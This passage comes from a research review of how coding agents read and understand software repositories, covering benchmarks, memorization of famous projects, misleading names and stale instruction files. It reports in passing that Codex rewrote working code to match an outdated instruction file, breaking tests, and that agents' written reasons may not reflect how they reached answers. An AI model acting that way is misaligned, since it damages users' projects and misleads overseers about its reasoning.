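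Kim, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Coherence Collapse* (2026). In the SWE-agent harness, GPT-5 had edited the right functions in 68% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified. Finding the code is still a problem in some repositories, however. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, GPT-5 had edited the right functions in 31% of its failures, and in 41% it opened the right files without reading the right functions.

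Naur's standard is harder to apply because a run that ends with one patch does not test whether the agent could justify the design or handle an unforeseen request.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent has to decide when it has read enough to edit, and later when the work is finished. Ada made only the first kind of decision. Its stopping points scored 0.63 with a turn budget and 0.72 without one, but the three judge models gave the same rating to only about a fifth of the conclusions.

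In the coached runs, judge models monitored GPT-4.1's work, and a coach could add hints or reject its attempts to finish. Ada took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files as without coaching. It mostly used the extra steps to outline files and read lines, and it followed definitions and uses hardly more than before. Many runs ended with Ada repeatedly trying to conclude and the coach rejecting each attempt. The judges rated ten of 24 conclusions as well supported without coaching and three of 24 with it.

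So the agent read far more and, according to the judges, gave less well-grounded answers. But on a sample of 50 conclusions, the judges' ratings of how well the evidence supported an answer did not track the human annotator's (a correlation of −0.135). Each of the coach's messages also told the agent that something was wrong, so the amount of reading was not the only thing that changed. The experiment is evidence against this kind of coaching, but it provides little evidence about whether more reading is harmful.

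Coding agents often keep working after they have solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that, across five models and three benchmarks, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch, depending on the setting. Agents spent most of these later steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the fix. Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the agent wrote exactly the same patch as the human and later destroyed it.

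This looks wasteful only in hindsight, because the agent does not see the tests that decide its score. A programmer who had just fixed the refund bug would also want to check the whole-cents rule. According to *Done, But Still Working* (2026), stopping at the first test they pass helps some agents and hurts others. It helps DeepSeek-V4-Flash because its later changes break more than they repair.

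### The human models and the evidence from agents

| Human model | Matching agent behaviour | Evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brooks: guess, then look for confirmation | Works from one explanation and may not recover if it is wrong | Wei; Shen and colleagues | Moderate: the restarts show where a run was lost, but not which idea was wrong |
| Soloway and Ehrlich: familiar plans and conventions | Opens files that such projects usually have | Zhuo and Liu | Weak: relies on a model's ratings |
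| Letovsky: questions and conjectures | Writes thoughts that mostly follow from the last result | Bouzenia and Pradel | Good for the text, weak for the reasoning behind it |
| Pennington: control flow first, purpose later | Finds the code but can misjudge what it is for | Mehtiyev and Assunção; Kim and colleagues | Weak: does not show which the agent understood first |
| Von Mayrhauser and Vans: switching between strategies | Alternates between outlines, close reading and notes | Zhuo and Liu | Good that agents switch, weak on why |
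| Ko and colleagues: search, relate, collect | Searches and follows links; the context window does the collecting | Bouzenia and Pradel; Badertdinov and Golubev | Strong for searching, weaker for the rest |
| Pirolli and Card: information scent | Returns to central files and moves between related ones | Zhuo and Liu | Weak: memory could produce the same routes |
| Littman and colleagues: systematic or as needed | Reads a small part of the code; better agents edit later | *Agent trajectories as programs*; Mehtiyev and Assunção | Strong that reading is selective, weak that reading more causes success |
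| Naur: a theory of the program | None that a single patch could reveal | None | None |

### Why a trajectory is not a mental model

A trajectory shows which text the model received, but not what the model understood from it. When `handlers.json` appears in an agent's trajectory, the agent may have worked out from it that `by_item.py` is the live handler, or it may have ignored the relevant line. An agent may also know a file from training without ever opening it.

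Some reading patterns come from the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 read files with a command for printing selected lines about 60% of the time in a simple harness, but only about 3% of the time in Claude Code, which has its own tool for reading files. This difference reflects the available tools, not how the model understands code. Li and colleagues measure the share of steps before the first edit to detect agents that keep exploring without settling on a change, but an agent that explores for a long time could equally be reading carefully.

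The reasons an agent writes down may not be the real ones. When Zhuo and Liu told Ada to rely on evidence rather than prior knowledge, its routes through the code stayed almost the same. They detected only a slight effect, mainly in what Ada wrote. They also cite research in which changing the intermediate steps of a model's written reasoning often left its answer the same, which suggests that models sometimes explain an answer they have already reached.

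People who read trajectories can also be misled. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. The models picked the step where the agent's chance of success fell most in only seven of 188 answers. The two newest models also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator with a software background marked fewer false mistakes, but the agent's chance of success had not fallen at five of the ten marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

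Thinking aloud has similar problems, since programmers may not know why they opened a file. But psychologists could also test what programmers remembered of the code. A trajectory contains no such independent test, so to find out what an agent has understood, researchers have to question it or change the code and check whether it detects the change.

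## How accurate is the picture an agent forms?

In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li and colleagues tested what agents had understood by changing the code, but most researchers test this by asking the agent questions. They ask for a map of the system, an explanation of how something works, or the value a piece of code will return. An agent can't pass most of these tests with a lucky edit, because they don't require a patch.

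### Maps of a generated codebase

In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) used a program to generate three small Python codebases, so each has an exact answer key. Each codebase has 27 to 30 files and processes data in stages. The stage files have uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`, and a few other files are unused leftovers.

The agent gets 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for text. After every third action it has to write down its map of the system, a structured list of the files it knows about, the links between them and any project rules it has noticed. Writing the map does not use up an action. The map must distinguish four kinds of link:

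| Kind of link | Share of links | Example from the refund repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import | 67% | `checkout.py` imports `pricing/discount.py` |
| Function call | 17% | `checkout.py` calls `apply_discount` when a customer pays |
| Link through a settings file | 9% | `service.py` loads `by_item.py` because `handlers.json` lists it |
| Data flow | 7% | `checkout.py` charges the price that `pricing/discount.py` returns |

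An agent that only follows imports will miss the other three kinds of link, which make up about a third of the total. For some of these, it will still detect that the two files are connected. In the refund repository, an import, a function call and a data flow all join `checkout.py` to the same file, so the agent finds the connection but misses how the two files work together. The link from `service.py` to `by_item.py` is harder to find because no import joins those files.

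A link counts as correct only if the agent gives both files and the kind of link exactly. Sapunov compared six models with simple rules, which are ordinary programs that open files in a fixed or random order and extract the links automatically:

| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Rule: settings files first, then imports | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
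| Rule: files at random | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Two models beat every rule by a small margin. Almost everything Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported was correct, but it left out half of the links. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and the best rule all found every link that ran through a settings file. No model reported more than 18% of the function calls. The models may have noticed some of the calls they left out, since an agent that lists the import and considers the call covered gets no credit for the call.

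Each codebase also contains 15 or 16 planted project rules, such as that one stage must not import another directly. Under more lenient scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 0.78 on these rules and GPT-5.3-Codex reached 0.74.

### Exploring, or seeing everything at once

Sapunov also varied how two of the models received the code and whether they could see their earlier maps. The figures are F1 scores for links:

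| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explores, with its earlier maps in view | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Explores, and draws one map at the end | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Explores, but its earlier maps disappear | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Receives all the files at once, and draws one map | 0.46 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better when it explored than when it received all the files, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash did much worse when it explored. Sapunov suggests that 30 files at once were too much for GPT-5.3-Codex. But when it explored, it could also build on several earlier maps, so the fairer comparison is with the run in which it explored and drew only one map, at the end. That comparison reduces the advantage of exploring from 0.22 to 0.08, which is less than the model's scores varied between codebases.

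The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash remains in both comparisons. It scored 0.56 when it received the files that GPT-5.3-Codex had chosen to open, in the same order. Sapunov concludes that having to make decisions hurt Gemini's understanding, but part of the gap may exist because GPT-5.3-Codex chose more useful files.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.14 higher when its map stayed in view than when it drew only a final map. Drawing maps that then disappeared lowered its score compared with not drawing them, so the benefit seems to come from rereading the map rather than writing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for links did not improve, but its score for project rules rose from 0.27 to 0.52.

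Some maps got worse as the agent read more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its best map after nine actions, then lost 12 correct links from one map to the next. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five components it had examined most recently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never dropped a correct link. Sapunov suspects that the unstable models wrote a new summary each time instead of updating the previous one. If so, they may have left out links that they could still have worked out from the conversation.

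These results come from three codebases with the same basic design, and each model explored each codebase only once. The wording of the prompt also affected scores a great deal. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.56 to 0.68, and the lower score would have put it below the best rule. On project rules, every model scored zero until Sapunov added definitions and worked examples. Of 40 incorrect links that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported, only two were invented, while almost half gave the wrong kind of link. A low score in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood the code, but a high score is stronger evidence that it has understood, because an agent is unlikely to produce dozens of exact links by accident.

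### Questions from real developers

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 questions that developers had asked on GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to many open-source projects. Unlike many bug reports, these questions usually don't include an error message that points to the faulty file. They cover 15 programming languages and 50 projects, which were all started since January 2024 and average about 1,200 files each.

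For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a checklist of one to four items based on the answer that the developers had accepted. The checklist is worth nine points in total, and a clear, well-organised answer earns one more. Twenty models then answered the questions in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, so Yang and colleagues did not test it.

GPT-5.2 scored highest with 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 62.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 got full marks most often, but on only 27.5% of the questions. GPT-5.2 earned the point for clarity 84.7% of the time but only 60.3% of the points for content, so a clear explanation is a poor sign that the content is right. Newer models did not always do better; GPT-5.4, for example, scored 60.4%.

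Yang and colleagues had the same model grade answers repeatedly, using both the checklist and an older method that rates an answer's overall quality. The checklist scores varied about half as much on average, but consistent grades can still be wrong. In that comparison, GPT-5.2 got 91.3% for overall quality and 76.3% with the checklist, and repeating the grading cannot show which score is closer to an expert's opinion.

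Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers of three models that scored below 60% by what had gone wrong:

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterpretation: finds the code but analyses it incorrectly | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| Shallow explanation: vague or incomplete | 38.5% | 21.0% | 25.0% | 28.2% |
| Context miss: does not find the relevant files | 17.7% | 21.0% | 18.0% | 18.9% |
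| Edit bias: proposes changes instead of explaining the system | 10.4% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Hallucination: refers to things that do not exist | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

All three models misread the relevant code more often than they failed to find it. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in failed patches, as did Mehtiyev and Assunção. The exact share of each type of error is less reliable. Yang and colleagues manually checked the answers labelled as edit bias, but they relied on Gemini 3 Flash, one of the 20 models tested, to distinguish misinterpretations from shallow explanations.

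### Edit bias and the symlink

Suppose a developer at the refund shop asks how to switch refunds to a different handler. The developer only needs to change one line in `handlers.json`. An agent with edit bias might instead propose rewriting `service.py` to accept a new option, because it has not worked out that the program already has one.

Yang and colleagues' main example comes from the adk-python project. A user asked for a setting to control where the program saves its logs. The program was crashing on Windows because the user lacked the permissions needed to create a symlink, a file that points to another file. GPT-5.2 explained at length how to add the setting, but the program would then have tried to create the symlink in a different folder and crashed again. The maintainer solved the problem by having the program copy the file instead of linking to it.

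GPT-5.2 got none of the checklist points for identifying or fixing the cause. "Edit bias" is an odd name for this mistake, since the maintainer also proposed an edit. GPT-5.2 answered the literal request without accounting for why the user had made it.

### How much of the answer is memory?

The projects in *RepoProbe* are fairly new, so a model is less likely to know the answers already. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has 720 questions about 15 open-source Python projects, most of them long established. The questions are modelled on those that developers ask in GitHub issues. GPT-5.1 in OpenHands scored highest, with 70.8 out of 100. But GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 without seeing any code, so access to the repository added only about nine points.

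Models can earn points without seeing the code partly because of how answers are scored. An answer can earn up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, and a fluent guess will do well on some of these. On correctness alone, GPT-5.1 scored 9.6 out of 20 without the code and 12.3 with it.

On average, the models scored highest on questions about why the code was the way it was (69.8) and lowest on questions about how the system's parts fit together (61.8). Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *SWE-QA-Pro*. They chose 26 less familiar projects and removed questions that models could answer well without the repository. On the remaining 260 questions, agents were best at saying where something was and had much more trouble explaining reasons, especially those behind design decisions. They also struggled with code that depends on configuration,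 as the refund shop's does.

Peng and colleagues think that models answer "why" questions well when a project's comments or documents state the reasons. In well-known projects, a model could also have learned the reasons in training. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking four models the same 528 questions with and without the repository. The average score was 0.50 without the repository and 0.86 with the code, whether or not comments and documents were included. Without the repository, the models did best on "why" questions, possibly because they remember reasons more easily than details of the code.

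The gap between Zhang and colleagues' scores of 0.86 and the 62.7% in *RepoProbe* may come from how the questions were written. *RepoProbe* used questions from people who were stuck, while Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 explore the code, write an answer and then derive a question from it. An agent with the same tools as those tested had therefore already answered each of their questions by reading the code.

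A third benchmark, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, has 124 questions with answers written by experts. Its highest score by the end of May 2026 was 45.4, for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% on *Code-QA-Bench* with the full repository, 62% on *RepoProbe* and 33% on *SWE Atlas*. These scores can rank models on the same questions, but they don't measure how much of a codebase a model understands.

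### Predicting what the code does

Grading by a model is a weakness of all these question benchmarks. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, avoided it with a benchmark called RepoReason. They took tests from seven Python projects, hid the value each test expects, and ran the code to get the correct value. The agent could not run anything, so it had to work out the value by reading.

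In the refund repository, a task of this kind might require the agent to say what `service.py` returns for a 1,999-cent item when the customer has a 15% discount. The correct answer is currently 1,999, because `by_item.py` ignores discounts. An agent that mistook `simple.py` for the live handler would give a lower number, immediately revealing the mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, getting 67.0% of the 2,492 tasks right but only 47.4% of the hard ones. The researchers had altered the inputs so that models could not rely on remembered tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 73.2% with the original tests and 61.0% with the altered ones.

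Agents made more mistakes when they had to read more code or follow more steps, and above all when the answer depended on more separate pieces of information. In one task, an agent had to list all routes of at most two steps through a network. It understood the network and found the routes, but forgot the limit and included some routes of three and four steps. An agent working on refunds could similarly find the right handler and discount but forget that amounts must be in whole cents. The number of pieces explains only a small part of the results, however, as its correlation with accuracy was between −0.16 and −0.23, depending on the model.

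A coding agent would normally run the test and read the value. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, October 2026) shows how much being able to run code matters on generated editing tasks, such as removing dead code or passing a new value through a chain of functions. Models without tools got worse as the tasks grew. Agents in GitHub Copilot's harness mostly stayed near perfect, often because they wrote short scripts to do the work.

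The researchers then designed a task that is hard to solve with a script. The agent gets two classes whose calculations are mostly the same but written differently, such as `3 * a` in one and `a + a + a` in the other. It has to move everything the classes share into a common parent class and leave only the real differences in the original two. Accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200, even though the agents included newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

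The edited code still behaved correctly in more than 90% of cases. In most failures, the agent left shared lines duplicated because it had not found exactly where the classes differed. Duplicated lines are a milder problem than a broken program. An agent that leaves code alone when it is unsure also gets the same score as one that never notices the match. The task tests editing as well as understanding, so it supplements the question benchmarks but can't replace them.

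### Naur's criteria for having a theory

Naur thought that someone with a theory of a program can explain how its parts relate to the world, justify them, and respond sensibly to a request for a change. Sapunov's maps test something more basic, since an ordinary program can list every import in a codebase and doing so takes no understanding of what the code is for. An agent with a perfect map might know which files are connected but not why.

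*RepoProbe* comes closest to the first criterion. In the symlink case, the maintainer connected a request for a new setting to a Windows permission and the operation that needed it. GPT-5.2 had access to the same code but did not make the connection. The standard is demanding, though, because the answer key comes from people who know the project well. Yang and colleagues did not ask human newcomers the same questions, and they might also have missed many of the points.

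The results of Lyu and colleagues are more relevant to justification than those of Peng and colleagues, because a model that repeats a reason from its training data may not be able to defend it. Disagreeing with the agent and seeing how it responds would be a good way to test this, but in all of these benchmarks the agent answers only once, and a grader scores that answer.

There is even less evidence on how agents respond to new requests. Sapunov's software can change a codebase while the agent is exploring and check whether the agent corrects its map, but Sapunov has not yet published results from this. The class-merging task requires an agent to recognise that two different-looking calculations are the same. This differs from the sense of similarity that Naur considered essential, because algebra can settle whether two calculations match, and Naur had in mind a similarity that no set of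 rules could capture.

A better test would be to let an agent study the refund shop, then introduce store credit and ask whether the whole-cent rule applies to it. Nothing in the repository mentions the bank, so the agent should say that the code doesn't explain the rule and ask someone who knows. *RepoProbe* cannot show whether an agent would do this, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the repository can answer.

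## Which surface cues do agents use in place of understanding?

Agents can often fix a bug by relying on surface cues, without working out how the surrounding code fits together. A folder called `refunds` probably contains the refund code, and a model may have memorized where a famous project keeps its login code. These cues are quick to use and usually right. Researchers measure how much agents depend on them by removing or falsifying a cue without changing what the program does. An agent that has worked out how the code behaves should still succeed, though it may need more time.

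### How little agents read

Li and colleagues first counted how many files agents opened in the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agents solved. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of its solved tasks and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more files, but still at most three in 55.7% of its solved tasks.

This is the most selective form of as-needed reading, and it is sensible for many of the tasks. Most need a change to only one file, and *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) found that 27% of the issues reveal that file's location. An agent that opens the file, sees the fault and passes the tests has missed nothing it needed. But the count can't show what the agent would have done if it had opened the wrong file first.

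### Three changes to a repository

To find out, Li and colleagues altered the file that each task required changing, and its surroundings, in three ways. Suppose that `by_item.py` in the refund repository also rejects returns after 30 days:

```python
from datetime import date

def refund(item, customer):
    if (date.today() - item.sold_on).days > 30:
        return 0
    return item.price
```

After all three changes, the repository would contain something like this:

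```
refunds/by_item/__init__.py   loads flux_cinder.py under the old name
refunds/flux_cinder.py        the handler that runs, formerly by_item.py
refunds/flux_ember.py         a lookalike with the date check reversed; never runs
refunds/dependency_1.json     {"k7": 30}
proxy_a.py to proxy_d.py      each passes on the date library from the next
```

- The handler no longer imports `date` directly. It imports an oddly named object from `proxy_a.py`, which gets it from `proxy_b.py`, and so on through four layers to the real library.
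- The handler has a meaningless new name. `handlers.json` still lists `refunds.by_item`, but that is now a folder whose only job is to load `flux_cinder.py`. Lookalike files sit beside the real one.
- The number 30 has moved to a JSON file, and the handler looks it up by its key, `k7`.

The program behaves as before. Li and colleagues checked this by running the existing tests, and confirmed that the human fix still worked in each altered repository. Eight models then attempted the same issues in the same simple harness:

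| Model | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Files opened, original | Files opened, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 4.7 | 26.9 |
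| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Average | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

Each change lowered success on its own, and the three together lowered it further. The agents depended partly on the missing cues. Without those cues, they opened almost three times as many files and kept about three quarters of their success rate.

The table also gives little evidence that reading few files is itself the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened about two files per task in the original repositories, and its success rate had a relative drop of 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 17 files per task, and its success rate had a relative drop of 23%.

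### Testing the connections directly

An agent can sometimes fix an issue without understanding the altered structure. Li and colleagues therefore turned each change into a task of its own. In the refund repository, the three new tasks might be:

- restore `proxy_b.py` after someone has emptied it
- work out which file the `by_item` folder should load, after someone has deleted the reference to `flux_cinder.py`
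- restore the key `k7` when the JSON file contains only the value 30

A fourth group kept the original issues whose human fix changed several files.

| Task | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Restore the chain of imports | 17.2% |
| Fix an issue that spans several files | 17.9% |
| Identify the file that runs | 28.3% |
| Match the values to their keys | 33.9% |

Success averaged 25.3% across all the tasks, down from 66.8%. The two figures mostly measure different jobs, because in three of the four groups the task was no longer to fix a bug. In the group with several files, the only one that kept the same job, success fell from about 35% to 18%.

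The direct tests are more useful for comparing models. MiniMax-M2.7 solved more of the original issues than any other model but only 14.8% of the new tasks, so its high score on issues was a poor guide to whether it could trace these connections.

### Exploration drift and RepoAnchor

In the altered repositories, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more files before their first edit and spent a larger share of each run exploring. After searching or reading, they were more likely to explore again and less likely to edit. Li and colleagues call this exploration drift, meaning that an agent sees more of the repository but doesn't use what it finds to decide what to change.

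The action counts alone can't establish drift. If an agent reads four files and then edits, an edit follows one in four of its exploring actions. In a more tangled repository, the agent may need to read ten files first, which lowers that share to one in ten.

Li and colleagues also gave the two agents structural hints. For example, they told the agents that files starting with `proxy_` formed a chain of imports and that some files were decoys, but not which file was which. With the hints, GPT-5's success rate at restoring import chains rose from 11% to 82%. Its success rate at identifying the file that runs rose from 36% to 61%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 60% to 85%.

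So the agents could trace most of these connections once they knew what kind to look for. This fits the explanation that they had failed to organise what they read. It also fits a less interesting one, that they did not expect anyone to build a project this way until they read the hints.

In response, Li and colleagues built RepoAnchor, a method that makes the agent produce its own overview. In the first stage, an agent explores the repository without attempting the task. It writes a file, `INSTRUCTION.md`, that lists the relevant files, what each does and which files use it. The file also records what the agent learned by running code and what remains unclear. In the second stage, an agent reads this summary, checks any doubtful points and does the task.

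All four models tested this way improved on all four kinds of task. Writing a summary may be the reason, but the instructions for the first stage also told the agent not to trust file names and to run code for evidence. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the summary from the effects of those instructions or the extra work. It also used only the altered repositories, so it is weak evidence that a summary would help in an ordinary repository.

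### Do ordinary changes have the same effect?

A file called `flux_cinder.py` would slow down a human too, and Li and colleagues' main results include no human baseline. This raises the question of whether agents have the same trouble with changes that programmers actually make.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a different task, finding security flaws. An agent had to write an input that crashed a program with a known flaw but not the repaired version. Zhu and colleagues collected common kinds of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) from about 2,000 real changes to C and C++ projects. They applied the 21 most common kinds to other projects and checked that the programs behaved the same afterwards. For comparison, they made six artificial changes, such as renaming variables,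 deleting comments and adding dead code.

| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Flaws found |
| --- | --- |
| Original code | 63.3% |
| After artificial changes | 45.0% |
| After ordinary refactoring | 36.8% |

The ordinary changes hurt performance more. In Mongoose, a real networking library, a programmer had moved part of a routine into a new function, leaving two related calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the version before this change, but in the later version it followed false leads until its budget ran out.

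The fall from 63.3% is probably somewhat overstated, because Zhu and colleagues selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve with the original code, which favours the original over any other version. This selection doesn't explain why refactoring did more harm than the artificial changes, since it affects both in the same way. The average across all models tested, including Claude Mythos 5.2, also fell, from 32.8% to 19.1%.

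When Zhu and colleagues also told the agent which kind of change they had made, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rose by 25.9 percentage points on the artificial changes but by only 3.5 points on the refactored code. The large effect of structural hints in the earlier experiment may therefore be typical of artificial puzzles. An agent told that code had been moved into helper functions would still have to follow the calls.

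These results address much of the objection that the altered repositories were unnatural. There is still no human baseline, which matters because people may also find flaws more easily in some versions of a program than in others.

### Memory of famous projects

Renaming a file in Django removes a clue about what the file does and also makes the model's memory of Django less useful. The second effect may explain some of the losses in the altered repositories.

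Liang and colleagues gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 a project's name and the text of an issue, but no access to the code, and asked which file needed the fix. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, naming the right file for 76% of issues. On 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, even the best models were right only a little more than half the time. When Liang and colleagues excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the other projects.

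The models may still have guessed some paths from the issue, and the other projects may have less predictable layouts. A second test avoids this problem. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They broke the new code into overlapping sequences of five tokens and measured what share also appeared in the human fix. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. The layouts and coding styles are the same in both groups, so memory is the more likely explanation for the difference.

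Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested what happens when an agent can read the code but can't recognise it. Their software sits between the agent and the repository and translates names in both directions, so Django's `QuerySet` might appear to the agent as `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issue, reordered the functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it.

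| Model | Original | All four changes | New names only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% on 300 tasks with especially strong signs of memorization. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two percentage points, so the agents depended much more on the names in the code than on the wording of the task.

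The agents also took more actions when the names were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions by type for two models and found that more than 80% were exploration. On a Django task involving the method `get_FOO_display`, an agent that could search for Django's usual names found the code almost at once and finished in 37 actions. With unfamiliar names, it submitted the same patch after 217 actions. The agent could understand the code without its memory of Django, but it needed nearly six times as many actions to do so.

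The new names could have made the tasks harder for anyone, since "ledger" describes a database query poorly. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) both before and after the changes, which suggests that memory explains the losses on the older tasks. But a loss in proportion to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance variation could easily offset a loss that small.

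In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) isolated memory by asking models to update code without letting them open any files. The task was to move the code from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data. When the researchers also renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 attempts by seven models passed exactly the same 24 of 79 tests. Models from different companies had similar gaps because they had all learned the same public library.

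When models worked with four invented libraries, which they could not have remembered, none of their 154 attempts succeeded without the code. When the prompt included the rules and source files, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the 12 requirements. A model therefore needs the facts, but it can get them from either reading or memory. This may be why Mohammadi and colleagues found that what agents read on SWE-bench no longer predicted whether they succeeded.

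### Misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, compared how uninformative and misleading names affect models' understanding of code. They replaced the names in short pieces of code first with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, then with names from unrelated code. Performance generally fell at each step. With the misleading names, the models' descriptions often shifted towards what the names suggested, even though the code did something else.

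Good names carry real information about what a piece of code is for, but its output depends only on its operations. *When Names Disappear* (2025) therefore tests models on both purpose and output. A model that describes `func0` less well than `apply_discount` may have lost useful evidence. Predicting a different output because a variable has a different name is a clearer mistake.

Unlike most of these experiments, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with humans. The researchers used results from 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of functions of fewer than 15 lines, and gave the same functions to small models.

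| | Original names | Misleading names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 34.2% |

Misleading names hurt the two strongest models more than the students as a whole, and about as much as the beginners. The experienced students did better with the misleading names, perhaps because they stopped relying on names and followed the code. But each group of students was small, so the improvement may be due to chance.

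The models in both experiments are small or old, and none worked as an agent that could run the code. There is less evidence about stronger models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model turned deliberately scrambled code into a readable version but kept plausible but wrong names.

### Stale documents

Instruction files can go out of date, as the refund repository's README has. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how recent models respond to outdated statements in such files.

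In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed about a convention. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex each added a feature to every project twice. Their new code followed the file in 90.1% of the choices and the existing code in 4.2%.

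Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu think this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction but receives code as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority. To test this, they added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of the choices, so they could evidently read it well enough to copy its conventions. Their original behaviour was closer to obedience than to misunderstanding, and it was not clearly wrong, because a team might write "use `print`" when it wants to move away from logging.

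Such doubts apply less to a false statement about where something is. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three outdated lines in real projects' instruction files. They planted small bugs in the projects and ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on them in Claude Code, with each line left unchanged, corrected or removed.

| What the outdated line gave | Runs that used the old path |
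| --- | --- |
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| The folder to use when adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line when the task led them to what the line described. Every fix ended with running tests, so nearly every run used the old test command. In the second project, agents searched the old folder in almost every run when the bug report was vague. Even when the report named the faulty function and its correct module, Sonnet searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs. In the third project, no task required the file the outdated line described, and no agent looked for it.

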